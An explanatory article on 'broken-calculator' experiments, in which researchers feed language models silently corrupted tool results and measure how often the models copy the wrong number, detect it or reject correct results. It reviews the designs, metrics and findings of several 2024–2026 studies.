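# Broken-calculator experiments: do language models trust wrong arithmetic from their tools?

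## What a broken-calculator experiment is and how it is built

A broken-calculator experiment tests what a language model does when a tool gives it wrong arithmetic. Language models, which chatbots and coding assistants run on, are programs that produce text in reply to text. Researchers give the model a problem such as 12 × 12, along with a calculator or a program that runs computer code, which they have altered to return a wrong number. The wrong number appears in place of the right one, with no error message. The researchers then check whether the model's final answer contains the wrong number, the right one or something else, and whether it warns that the tool seems faulty.

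Developers connect calculators to language models because the models are relatively weak at exact computation, so some reliance on the tool is intended. A model that copies a wrong logarithm it could never have worked out alone has arguably done what its developers wanted, but one that copies 216 as the answer to 12 × 12 has given up a correct answer it could have produced itself. Much of the design of these experiments is meant to distinguish these two cases.

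Most of the evidence comes from two studies. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) showed wrong calculator results to five now outdated models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 recent models a tool that runs Python code and altered the tool's output. It also ran parallel tests in which the tool was web search or a second language model.

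### The tool loop

A language model uses a calculator in a loop. It reads the problem and writes an expression or a few lines of code, such as `print(12 * 12)`. Software around the model recognises this text as a request, has a program run it, and appends the output as text to everything the model has read so far. The model then writes either another request or its answer.

The leading models can use tools without human supervision. According to *From Proof to Program* (2025), they choose when to call a tool, run it in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine) and use the result in their reasoning.

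The model receives only the text that the tool returns and never observes the computation itself. The experimenter changes that text before it reaches the model. The code runs properly and the interpreter outputs 144, but a few extra lines of software replace 144 with 216. The characters 216 look the same to the model as they would if a sound interpreter had produced them.

### Silent errors

Some tool failures produce an error message. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model sends a calculator the expression 15 x 58, with the letter x in place of the multiplication sign, and the calculator returns an error, which shows that something needs fixing. A silent error, by contrast, is a wrong tool result that arrives in the normal format with no error message.

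Sun and colleagues trace wrong tool results to three sources. The input may be wrong, as with the letter x. The context may be incomplete, as when a household robot plans a route before it has opened the cupboards. Or the tool itself may fail even though its input and context are fine. To isolate this third source, experimenters use a broken calculator, which is a calculator or code interpreter they have altered to silently return wrong numbers.

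Real calculators hardly ever fail like this. In their overview of tool errors, Sun and colleagues list no failures of the tool itself for calculators and code interpreters, and they attribute most errors of such deterministic programs to bad input. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) does name software bugs, stale state, faulty integration and deliberate manipulation as ways a mathematical tool could return a well-formed but false answer. But silent errors ordinarily come from tools such as search engines, object detectors and other language models, which routinely produce wrong outputs without any warning. Researchers break a calculator because it is easy to control, and the results apply to those other tools only to the extent that models treat them as they treat calculators.

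Arithmetic gives the experimenter considerable control. Each problem has one right answer, which the experimenter can compute to any precision, and the experimenter can choose the exact size and direction of the calculator's error. The model can often solve the problem without the calculator, so the experimenter can measure its unaided ability first. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) give a further, practical reason in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. Arithmetic lets them check separately what the calculator should have returned, what it did return, which value the model used afterwards and what the model finally answered. Their comparison task, in chemistry, asks for molecular energies that the model has to look up and cannot recompute.

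Arithmetic is also easier to grade. Yang and colleagues could compare numbers by rule, whereas for web search they needed another language model to decide whether an answer matched the planted falsehood.

A model does not have to compute the full answer to flag a result as suspicious. Sun and colleagues give the example of 120 × 131. A person who cannot do the multiplication mentally would still expect a number above 10,000 that ends in zero, and so would doubt 15,723. The first of the two designs was built to find out whether models have usable expectations of this kind.

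### The 2024 design

Sun and colleagues used a program to generate 300 equations. Each combines three random integers with two operators chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication, as in 9 × (20 + 7). The integers come from −20 to 20 in the easy equations, from −100 to 100 in the medium ones and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the hard ones.

In this study, the researchers write both the calculator call and its result into the prompt, under the heading "Calculator API", so the models never call a calculator themselves. The prompt asks the model to refer to the tool output and give some reasoning before answering the equation. The basic version of the prompt gives no hint that the calculator might be wrong.

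Take (2 + 3) × 5, which is 25. The study has three ways of spoiling that result:

- Digit replacement changes one digit, and the prompt shows 21.
- A magnitude shift inserts or removes digits, and the prompt shows 205. Across the set these shifts range from a hundredth of the true value to a thousand times it.
- Sign inversion shows −25.

The three wrong results differ from the correct answer, 25, by 4, 180 and 50, but each is only a single-character edit away from it. The two measures can therefore differ greatly on which error is largest, and the study records both.

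The researchers first measured what each model could do without a calculator. They asked the question plainly, then with a request to reason step by step, then with that request and five worked examples. They also ran a version in which the calculator result was correct. Answers given with the broken calculator can therefore be compared with those given without a tool and with a working one. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini-1.5, all current or nearly current when Sun and colleagues published the study in November 2024.

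The design guarantees that every model sees exactly one tool result per problem and that the experimenter knows what that result was. However, the model cannot send the expression again or try the calculator on an easier sum, so it can only correct an error by working the equation out in text.

### The 2026 design

Yang and colleagues put the model back in the loop. Each of their 300 problems contains a single operation, with 50 problems each for addition, multiplication, division, modulo (the remainder after division), logarithm and exponentiation. The numbers are harder to work with than those used in 2024. Most operands lie between 0.001 and 1,000 and have up to three decimals. Signs are random for addition, multiplication and division, and operands for exponentiation go no higher than 10. One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, rounded to three decimals. The researchers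 computed the true answers with 50-digit arithmetic.

The model gets a tool named `python_executor`, which runs whatever Python code the model writes and returns the printed output. The instructions include the sentence "Use the tool to solve the problem" and contain no warning. In a separate set of runs without the tool, that sentence is "Solve the problem yourself" instead. The model may call the tool up to 50 times before it has to answer. The researchers ran every problem three times in each condition.

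The fault sits in the printed output. When the code runs successfully, the researchers' software replaces every number o in the output with a corrupted number o′:

o′ = s × o × r (upward), or o′ = s × o ÷ r (downward), where r = 1 + p/100.

Here s is +1 or −1 and determines whether the number keeps its sign. The size of the error depends on p, and the two conditions differ only in the range of p. Under P1, p lies between 1 and 100, so r lies between 1.01 and 2. Under P2, p lies between 101 and 10,000, so r lies between about 2 and 101. Each of the four combinations of direction and sign applies to 75 of the 300 problems.

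The researchers draw p log-uniformly, which means that the logarithm of p is spread evenly over its range. Under P1, a value between 1 and 10 is therefore as likely as a value between 10 and 100. The base-10 logarithm of p runs from 0 to 2 with a median of 1, so the median p is 10 and the median r is 1.10. A typical P1 error makes the result 10% too large, or about 9% too small when the software divides. A quarter of the draws fall below p = 3.2 and produce errors of around 3% or less. For P2, the median p is √(101 × 10,000), or about 1,005, and the median r is about 11, so a typical result is about eleven times the correct value or one-eleventh of it.

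For the logarithm above, the true answer is 7.047. A median P1 fault changes it to 7.751 or 6.406, and a median P2 fault changes it to roughly 78 or 0.64. In half of the problems, the number also changes sign. "P1" and "P2" describe only the change in the number's size, so even a P1 result can be absurd. For example, half of the corrupted exponentiation results are negative, although a positive number raised to a power is never negative.

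Rounding can erase the error when the true answer is very small. If the true answer is 0.010, an error of 1% gives 0.0101, which rounds back to 0.010, and a model that copied it would be right by accident. In such cases the researchers redraw p until the corrupted value differs from the true one after rounding.

#### One factor for the whole problem

The corruption factor stays fixed for a problem, however often the model calls the tool. Suppose a problem has r = 1.5, upward, with the sign kept. The model gets 216 every time it runs `12 * 12`. Rerunning the calculation, the most obvious way to check a suspicious result, therefore makes the wrong number look more reliable.

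If the model instead tries the tool on `2 + 2`, it gets 6. That is strong evidence of a fault, and it shows that the tool is multiplying results by 1.5, so the model can divide 216 by 1.5 to recover 144. Other checks may miss the fault, because multiplying every number by the same constant preserves sums but not products. A model that splits 144 into 100 and 44 and prints both parts sees 150 and 66, which add up to 216, so this check misses the fault. A model that prints 12 sees 18, and 18 × 18 is 324 rather than 216, which reveals the fault.

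Models also seem able to get around the fault, although this is an inference from the protocol and not a finding that Yang and colleagues report. Their software changes only numbers in printed output, and the arithmetic inside the interpreter is still correct. A model could therefore check a candidate answer by running `print(12 * 12 == 144)`, which should print True. Error messages should work as well, because the tool returns the original message when code fails. A program written to fail with its result in the message should therefore show the real 144.

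### Faults that disappear on a second try

In two smaller studies from October 2026, by contrast, repeating a corrupted call returns the true value. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi test Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematical problems, with tools that include calculators and algebra solvers. A hidden interceptor corrupts at most one tool call per trial.

Adeniji and colleagues use school-level word problems, and their software corrupts each calculator call independently with a probability of 0.15. To corrupt a whole number, the software changes it by 1 or 2 or swaps two neighbouring digits. It shifts any other number by 5%. A repeated call therefore has an 85% chance of returning the right result.

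Whether the fault is fixed or temporary affects how to interpret a correct final answer. With the fixed factor used by Yang and colleagues, a model that ends with the right number must have worked it out itself or found a way around the tool. With a temporary fault, a model may recover only because it ran the same line twice, perhaps out of habit. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge this about their own data. In one condition, the model reran an identical line in 11 of 55 corrupted trials, and the reruns returned the correct value.

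When each call is corrupted at random, a model that makes more calls is more likely to meet a fault. If the chance is 15% per call, a model that makes five calls has a 56% chance of meeting at least one fault (1 − 0.85⁵). Models also tend to make more calls when they are struggling. Adeniji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing faulted runs with clean ones as if the two groups had been split at random, because the faulted group contains more runs that were already going badly.

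### Base accuracy, adoption and override

Yang and colleagues summarise a model's behaviour in three numbers. Base accuracy is the share of attempts without the tool in which the model solves the problem correctly. The adoption rate is the share of runs with a corrupted tool in which the model gives the corrupted number as its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate counted only on problems the model solves correctly without the tool in at least two out of three attempts.

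An invented example with five problems shows how to calculate the figures. The model attempts each problem three times without the tool and three times with the corrupted tool.

| Problem | Correct without the tool (of 3) | Corrupted tool: wrong number copied | Corrupted tool: right answer | Corrupted tool: some other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
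| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nine of the 15 unaided attempts succeed, so base accuracy is 60%. The model copies the wrong number in seven of 15 runs, so the adoption rate is 47%. The override rate includes only problems A, B and C, because the model solves D and E too rarely by itself. The model copies the wrong number in three of the nine runs on those problems, so the override rate is 33%.

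The gap between 47% and 33% comes from problems on which the model had little basis for doubting the tool. The override rate is the better measure of misplaced reliance, but it is still imperfect. It includes problems such as C, which the model fails one time in three. The model may also need a long calculation in text to solve a problem without the tool, and it has no obvious reason to start one when the tool has already returned a result.

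Researchers use the word "override" for opposite outcomes. Yang and colleagues use it when the tool's number replaces the model's answer, while Adeniji and colleagues use "silent tool-output override" when the model's number replaces the tool's.

The adoption rate also depends on which runs are included in the denominator. In their general definition, Yang and colleagues include only cases in which the planted content appeared in a tool result. For the Python tool, however, their appendix includes all scheduled runs, and the published figures follow the appendix. For example, the 60.4% reported for GPT-5.4-nano under P1 is 544 adopting runs out of 900. Runs that broke off or ended without a readable number count as non-adoptions. By the study's numbers, these make up 263 of 25,200 runs, or about 1%.

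Runs in which the model never used the tool could matter more. In a separate collection with a correct tool, GPT-OSS-20B received no tool result in 52 of 300 runs. If that model skips the tool about as often in the corrupted condition, its adoption rate understates how often it copies a wrong number it has seen. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi handle the same problem by excluding 27 of the 248 trials to which they had assigned a corruption, because the model never called the targeted tool in those trials.

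### Why a fall in accuracy does not measure copying

These definitions are needed because a drop in accuracy can overstate how often a model copies the tool's wrong number. Suppose the model in the invented example gets all 15 runs right when the tool works and six right when the tool is corrupted. Its accuracy falls by 60 points, but it copies the wrong number in seven runs (47%). In the other two (13%), it gives a different wrong number, which is a separate failure and may even follow from distrust of the tool.

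The real data contain much larger gaps. In a side experiment on 100 of their problems, Yang and colleagues recorded both accuracy and adoption under P1. With correct results, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B both scored 100%. With corrupted results, Qwen3-30B fell to 23% and Gemma-4-31B to 17%, so judged by accuracy, Gemma-4-31B seems slightly more prone to adopting wrong results. But Qwen3-30B copied the wrong number in 58% of runs, compared with 28% for Gemma-4-31B. In 55 of its 100 runs, Gemma-4-31B ended with a number that was neither the correct answer nor the planted value.

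The study does not break those 55 runs down. One plausible explanation is that the model rejected the tool's result and then made a small error in its own calculation. The third decimal of a logarithm is hard to calculate without a tool, and the runs in this side experiment allowed only 300 tokens (word fragments) per turn. If so, Gemma-4-31B was less likely than the other model to accept the tool's wrong results, even though its accuracy was lower.

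Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a false number. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) notes that even with a working calculator, a model can misjudge whether to call it or make a mistake when using the result in the rest of its answer. Some runs never finish. In a 30-problem pilot by Adeniji and colleagues, the model nemotron-3-ultra gave no wrong answers but missed ten problems because those runs reached the step limit.

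This limits what the 2024 study can show. Sun and colleagues describe models that copy the incorrect output and invent a justification for it, but they report only accuracy for the answering task. Their results show that a broken calculator lowers accuracy, but not how much of the drop comes from copying.

### Detection and false rejection

All the figures so far concern the final number, not whether the model noticed that something was wrong. Detection means the model judges or explicitly states that the tool result is wrong or suspect, whatever it then answers.

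Two runs from the October studies show why detection needs to be measured separately from correction. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and the tool returned 88/5. The model wrote that the value was 16 and that the tool result appeared incorrect, ran the calculation again, received 16 and submitted it. In a run recorded by Adeniji and colleagues, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without calling the tool again or mentioning the discrepancy. Both models corrected the error, but only the first run contains a detection that can be counted.

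A model can also write that a result looks wrong and still submit it, so Yang and colleagues search the reasoning and the final answer separately. In the reasoning, they look for an explicit statement that a tool result is wrong, suspicious or implausible, or that it conflicts with another calculation. In the final answer, which is the only part an ordinary user is sure to read, they look for an explicit warning that the tool may be unreliable. The label for the reasoning also covers complaints about rounding or formatting, so a high count of stated conflicts does not necessarily mean that the model noticed the planted error.

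Sun and colleagues use a second, more direct task, in which the model only accepts or rejects the tool's result instead of solving the equation.

Automatic measures of whether a model checks a tool's answer are less reliable than measures of whether it copies the answer. Adeniji and colleagues had software label a run as verified when the model sent the same expression again. This rule misses models that recover in any other way, and it counts a model stuck in a loop as verifying. When human reviewers went over the labels, those for verification were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

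A model that called every tool result wrong would catch every planted error, but its calculator would be useless. Researchers therefore need to include correct results in the test and count false rejections, cases in which the model treats a correct result as wrong. Sun and colleagues added 300 correct results to their 300 wrong ones in the accept-or-reject task, so a model that rejects everything scores 50%, the same as one that accepts everything. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also run every problem with a tool that works correctly, and report how often the model flags a valid result as a "false-distrust rate".

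## How often the wrong number becomes the answer

On average, the 14 models tested by Yang and colleagues copied the code interpreter's wrong number into their final answer in about a third of runs under P1 and about a quarter under P2. The rate varied widely between models. Under P1, one model copied the wrong number in one run out of 20, and another in three out of five. In the older study by Sun and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply for some models and slightly for others.

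### Five models in 2024

The five 2024 models are all outdated now. The table shows the percentage of equations each model answered correctly. The first column of figures gives each model's best result from the three prompts without a tool.

| Model | Best without a tool | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Fall from first to last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 62.6 |
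| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 13.7 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 47.3 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 6.6 |

Sun and colleagues write in their main text that accuracy fell below the best result without a tool by "up to 47%". Their appendix table shows a larger fall of 62.6 points for GPT-3.5. The figure of 47 matches the fall for Command-R, so they probably overlooked GPT-3.5.

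Sun and colleagues did not count how often models copied the tool's wrong number, but the error rates in their table give an upper limit, because every copied answer is an error. Command-R copied at most 84% of the time, GPT-3.5 at most 77% and Gemini-1.5 at most 16%. The true rates were probably lower, since models also make their own mistakes. GPT-3.5 got 15% of the equations wrong even at its best without a tool.

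The size of the fall also depends on which prompts are compared. The first column takes the best of three prompts, which included worked examples for four of the five models. The broken-calculator column comes from a single prompt with no examples. For example, GPT-4 got 64.0% right when asked the equation directly, without a tool, but 76.0% with a broken calculator. The calculator prompt left space for reasoning before the answer, while the direct question did not ask for any.

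The comparison is fairer when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning both with and without the broken calculator. In those runs, GPT-3.5 falls from 79.7% to 46% with the broken calculator, Command-R from 52.3% to 29% and Command-R+ from 75.7% to 60%. GPT-4 loses only three points, and Gemini-1.5 scores slightly higher with the broken calculator (93%) than without one (90.3%). When the prompts also include worked examples, GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher with the tool (87%) than without it (85.3%), while Command-R drops from 63.3% to 11%. The weaker models' losses were large but varied with the prompt, and the two strongest models lost little under any of these matched prompts.

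These figures compare a broken tool with no tool, which is more informative than comparing it with a working tool, because any tool will do worse when it returns false results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) makes this point about tool-using models in general and reports that persistently misleading results can be worse for a model than no results.

We can roughly estimate from the table how often a calculator can be wrong before it does more harm than good. A working calculator raised GPT-3.5's best unaided score by 13.4 points, and a broken one lowered it by 62.6. If those effects held for a calculator that fails only occasionally, GPT-3.5 would do better without it once more than about 18% of the calculator's results were wrong (13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 62.6)). The same calculation gives about 55% for Gemini-1.5. The uneven prompts described above affect both estimates.

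### Fourteen models in 2026

Yang and colleagues counted copied answers directly. The next table gives their results for the code interpreter, in percent.

| Measure | Mean of 14 models | 95% confidence interval | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 85.3 | 82.3 to 88.2 | 65.6 (Qwen3-30B) | 94.0 (Gemini-3.7-flash) |
| Adoption rate, P1 | 35.5 | 32.3 to 39.0 | 4.9 (Muse Glimmer) | 60.4 (GPT-5.4-nano) |
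| Adoption rate, P2 | 24.5 | 22.1 to 27.1 | 0.7 (Gemini-3.7-flash) | 54.7 (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Override rate, P1 | 33.5 | 30.4 to 36.9 | 4.7 (Muse Glimmer) | 60.2 (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Override rate, P2 | 22.7 | not reported | 0.0 (Gemini-3.7-flash) | 54.8 (GPT-5.4-nano) |

Under P1, models copied the wrong result in 35.5% of runs, or roughly 4,500 of 12,600 (900 runs per model). Under P2, the typical result was too large or too small by a factor of about eleven, and models still copied it in nearly a quarter of runs.

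Under P1, six models copied the tool's wrong number in 24% of runs or fewer, and the other eight did so in 38% or more, roughly two to three runs out of five. The same six had the lowest rates under P2, all below 10%, while the other eight ranged from 20% to 55%. The P1 average of 35.5% falls between the two groups.

The confidence intervals account for the choice of problems but not the choice of models. The researchers calculated them by drawing problems at random from their set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the average 2,000 times. If the 14 models were a random sample of all current models, which they are not, the variation among them would widen the interval for P1 adoption to roughly 25% to 46%. The average could easily have been ten points higher or lower with a different list of models.

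The list also leaves out the strongest systems, covering only small, inexpensive or openly available models. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 only on web search, where each copied the planted answer in about half the runs where it received one.

The figure for Muse Glimmer may be somewhat too high. Across P1 and P2, the grader counted 87 of its 1,800 runs as copies. Only 37 of those runs produced a separate answer to the user. In the other 50, the grader matched a number in the stored output that a user might never have seen. Counting only the 37 would make the rate about 2%.

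#### Ability gave little protection

Under P1, the override rate averages 33.5% and the adoption rate 35.5%, a difference of only two points. If models copied the wrong number mainly when they could not have solved the problem themselves, the override rate should be well below the adoption rate.

Part of the reason is that the two rates cover mostly the same runs. The models had a base accuracy of 85.3%, so counting only the problems they could solve removes few runs. It also means that difficulty can explain few of the copied answers. The four GPT models in the test had base accuracies between 85% and 94%, and they copied the wrong number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

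The adoption rates also show that most models would have done better without the tool. Copied answers are wrong by design, so GPT-5.4-mini, which copied in 48.8% of runs, can have been right in at most 51.2%. Without the tool, it was right in 93.1%. For 12 of the 14 models, the highest possible accuracy with the tool is below the accuracy without it, though for Gemini-3.7-flash the gap is only about two points and could be chance. For the other two, Muse Glimmer and Gemma-4-12B, the adoption rate alone does not show whether the tool lowered accuracy.

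These results don't show whether the 2026 models are better or worse than the 2024 models, because the two studies used different problems and measures and had no model in common.

### Word problems

A model that is simply told to compute a logarithm can check the result only against its own arithmetic. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GSM-Hard, a set of school-level word problems with the original numbers replaced by larger or more awkward ones.

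They began with its 1,319 problems and kept the 1,209 that also appear in a cleaned version of the original collection. They then dropped one defective problem, ten with revised answers, 298 whose numbers had not changed, and 29 in which rounding would have hidden the corruption. Seven models attempted the remaining 871 problems twice, once without the tool and once with P1 errors. This time, the software never reversed the sign.

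The models copied the wrong number in 21.5% of the runs in which they called the tool. The rate was 21.4% on problems they had solved without the tool.

The 21.5% rate is not directly comparable with the main average of 35.5%, so copying did not necessarily fall by 14 points. The main test included seven additional models, and half of its results had the wrong sign, which made models much less likely to accept them. The proper comparison uses only the seven models common to both tests and the single-operation problems where the software kept the sign. The table shows P1 adoption rates in percent.

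| Model | Single operations, sign kept | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 40.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.1 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 77.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9 | 33.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.9 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.1 | 36.4 |
| Mean | 66.1 | 21.5 |

On this comparison, copying was two thirds lower on the word problems than on the single operations, and it fell for every model. Greater unaided ability cannot explain the drop, because without a tool the seven models solved only 72.3% of the word problems, compared with an average of 86.7% of the single operations.

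The experiment does not identify the cause. A story may help, because a reader can tell that a weekly grocery bill should exceed the price of one item on it. The kind of arithmetic may also matter, since school problems involve a lot of addition and subtraction, and models in the main test copied wrong sums much less often than wrong products or logarithms. A word problem also has several steps, so a model that prints intermediate results has more chances to detect an inconsistency.

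Copying is also harder to count when a problem has several steps. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 4,126 screws each and sells 500 screws, and the software multiplies every printed number by 1.5. The model runs `3 * 4126` and gets 18,567 instead of 12,378. It then subtracts 500 in its text and answers 18,067. The tool caused this error, but the grader does not count it as adoption because 18,067 never appeared in a tool result. Such cases are less likely in the main test, where each problem has only one operation.

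Yang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for GSM-Hard with the corrupted tool, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 78.5% of runs ended with the right answer and how many ended with a wrong number derived from a corrupted one. The harm from the corrupted tool may therefore have fallen less than direct copying did.

### A calculation inside a larger task

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a longer task alone does not make models more careful. Six of the seven models, all except DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to find a literary fact, look up the number assigned to it in a table and then do one calculation. They used web search or a second language model for the fact and the code interpreter for the calculation. The researchers corrupted both tools, again keeping the sign of every number.

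When the interpreter returned a corrupted result, the six models copied it in 52.7% of the runs that paired the interpreter with web search and 55.0% of those that paired it with the second model. These rates are much closer to the same models' average of 64.9% on single arithmetic operations with the sign kept than to their average of 19.0% on GSM-Hard.

Overall accuracy fell from above 98% with working tools to 26.2% in one pairing and 19.8% in the other, though both false facts and false arithmetic contributed to the drop. The experiment is small, with 54 problems and one run per model in each condition. GPT-OSS-20B received corrupted results from both tools in only 10 or 11 of its 54 runs.

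In these tasks, the model found the fact and then gave the interpreter a calculation that was again a single operation. That is more like the main test than a word problem, and it fits the idea that what the model computes matters more than how long the task is.

### Disagreements that nobody planted

All of these experiments make the tool fail every time. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied disagreements that arise without tampering. They asked seven models the same questions twice, once telling them to rely only on memory and once telling them to rely only on tools. The questions came from five collections covering school and competition mathematics, science and general knowledge.

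GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of questions, about half of the conflicts, and both answers were wrong on 4.2%. On the remaining 2.7%, the model's own answer was right and the tool-based answer was wrong, which is the situation a broken-calculator experiment imitates. This situation was much more common for some smaller models, and reached 38.1% for Groq-LLaMA-3 8B.

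A tool-based answer can be wrong because the model wrote bad code or misread a correct result, so these percentages do not measure faulty calculators. Cheng and colleagues also report that, for most models, the model's own answer and the tool-based answer conflicted on well over 70% of arithmetic problems, but a conflict does not show which answer was wrong. Their study gives some idea of how often a model must choose between the two. The corrupted-tool experiments measure which it chooses when the tool is wrong.

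For comparison, *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on factual questions without arithmetic. When a tool returned a false result, the models kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.

### Were the models only following instructions?

All these rates may measure obedience more than misplaced trust, because the researchers asked the models to rely on the tool. The 2024 prompt contains "Refer to the tool output below", and the 2026 prompt contains "Use the tool to solve the problem". A model that returns the tool's number has arguably followed these instructions.

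The objection is partly right about the 2024 results. When Sun and colleagues added a short warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to check the tool's output, GPT-3.5's accuracy under step-by-step prompting rose from 46% to 81%. Much of its loss in accuracy was therefore due to the lack of these instructions in the original prompt.

Several findings suggest that the instruction cannot fully explain the 2026 results. Every model received the same sentence, yet adoption ranged from 4.9% to 60.4%. A model can also follow the instruction by running the code, doubting the output and working out the answer another way, because it requires a solution but not copying the output. Average adoption was also 11 points lower under P2 than under P1, whereas the size of the error should make no difference if models were only following an order to report the tool's number.

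In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the sentence about using the tool but also told six of the models to perform a different kind of check if the interpreter's result conflicted with what they knew or could derive. Average adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, so about three quarters of the copying remained. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4-nano's rate fell by almost half, from 60.4% to 31.3%, which suggests that the original wording accounted for a good part of its copying.

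The web-search prompt, by contrast, mentions that a search tool is available but does not tell the model to use it. Average adoption under P1 was still 68.0%, so high rates of copying do not require an instruction to use the tool. But a model cannot calculate who holds a public office, so it has more reason to rely on a search engine than on a calculator.

One result fits the objection well. When the researchers gave the same six models the wrong number as a statement in the user's message, adoption dropped from 40.2% to 1.8%. When they put it under a heading marked as context, the rate was 3.8%. The models were evidently able to reject these numbers outside the tool loop. But the researchers had also changed tool access and the structure of the exchange, as well as removing the instruction. Any of these differences, or several together, could have caused the drop.

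Isolating the effect of the instruction would require a run that offers the interpreter, omits the sentence about using it and changes nothing else. Yang and colleagues report no such run, so 35.5% is best read as the rate for models told to use the tool. The rate could be lower for models that merely have one available.

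## Which wrong results get through

Models copy some kinds of wrong result far more often than others. In the P1 runs by Yang and colleagues, they copied 13% of the corrupted sums but 57% of the corrupted logarithms. They copied results with the wrong sign about a quarter as often as wrong results with the right sign.

A person can spot many arithmetic errors without redoing the whole calculation. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042. The product must be positive because both factors are, and it must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. It must also lie between 40 × 80 = 3,200 and 50 × 90 = 4,500. The table applies these three checks to six wrong results. The first four are faults of the kinds used in 2024, and the last two are typical P1 and P2 errors.

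| Fault | Result | Sign check | Last-digit check | Size check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversed | −4,042 | caught | missed | missed |
| Last digit replaced | 4,047 | missed | caught | missed |
| Another digit replaced | 4,342 | missed | missed | missed |
| Digit inserted | 40,742 | missed | missed | caught |
| Multiplied by 1.1 | 4,446.2 | missed | caught | missed |
| Multiplied by 11 | 44,462 | missed | missed | caught |

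Only 4,342 passes all three checks. To find the error, one has to do the full multiplication or use a less familiar trick, such as adding up the digits. The result 4,446.2 fails the last-digit check because a product of whole numbers has no decimals. The last-digit check would rarely help with the products in the 2026 test, where most factors have three decimals and the model has to round its answer. A product there that is 10% too large and has the right sign can easily pass all three checks.

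A model can also check the form of an answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0, and the corrupted tool returned only the root 8. The model noted that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression and answered 3 and 8. Substituting 8 into the equation would not have revealed the missing root, because 8 is a correct solution.

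### The wrong sign

Under P1, the 14 models copied 56.3% of the wrong results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. On problems they could solve without the tool, they copied 50.9% and 15.5%, respectively.

Checking the sign takes very little work. The sign of a product or quotient depends only on the number of minus signs. The remainders and powers in this test are never negative, because all their operands are positive. A logarithm is positive if both the base and the number exceed 1, as almost all of them do here. Only a sum with mixed signs requires comparing the two numbers.

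Even so, some models often copied results with the wrong sign. Gemini-3.7-flash and Gemma-4-31B copied none of the 450 sign-reversed results they were due to receive, while GPT-OSS-120B copied 37.1% and GPT-5.4-nano 43.8%.

The older models also differed in which errors they caught. When Sun and colleagues asked five models to accept or reject calculator results, GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 were best at catching reversed signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R at catching shifts in magnitude, and Command-R+ at catching a wrong last digit. Most of the models caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, as expected if they used the last-digit check. Sun and colleagues suggest another cause, that models differ in how they split numbers into pieces and represent them internally.

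### Sums, products, powers and logarithms

The next table gives the P1 adoption rate for each operation in the 2026 test and a quick check that would expose many of the errors.

| Operation | Adoption rate (%) | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0 | Add the leading digits; compare the last digit |
| Modulo | 15.8 | The remainder is not negative and is smaller than the divisor |
| Division | 36.6 | Multiply the result by the divisor, roughly |
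| Multiplication | 42.7 | Count the minus signs; multiply the leading digits |
| Exponentiation | 48.0 | A power of a positive number is positive |
| Logarithm | 57.1 | Find the whole powers of the base on either side of the number |

Ease of checking explains part of this order. Sums are easy to recompute exactly. Most of the modulo problems are also simple because of how the researchers drew the numbers. They drew both numbers evenly from the same range, so in about half the problems the first number is smaller than the second and is itself the remainder. For example, 312.5 modulo 800 is 312.5. In another quarter, a single subtraction gives the answer.

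Models copied wrong products more often than wrong sums whether or not the sign was correct, so wrong signs don't explain the difference. When the sign was correct, models copied 20.5% of wrong sums and 64.4% of wrong products. The wrong result had the correct sign in half the problems for each operation, so the overall rates imply that models copied about 5% of the sums and 21% of the products with reversed signs. A product's sign is at least as easy to check as a sum's, so this gap suggests that models caught wrong sums mainly by redoing the addition, which exposes any error.

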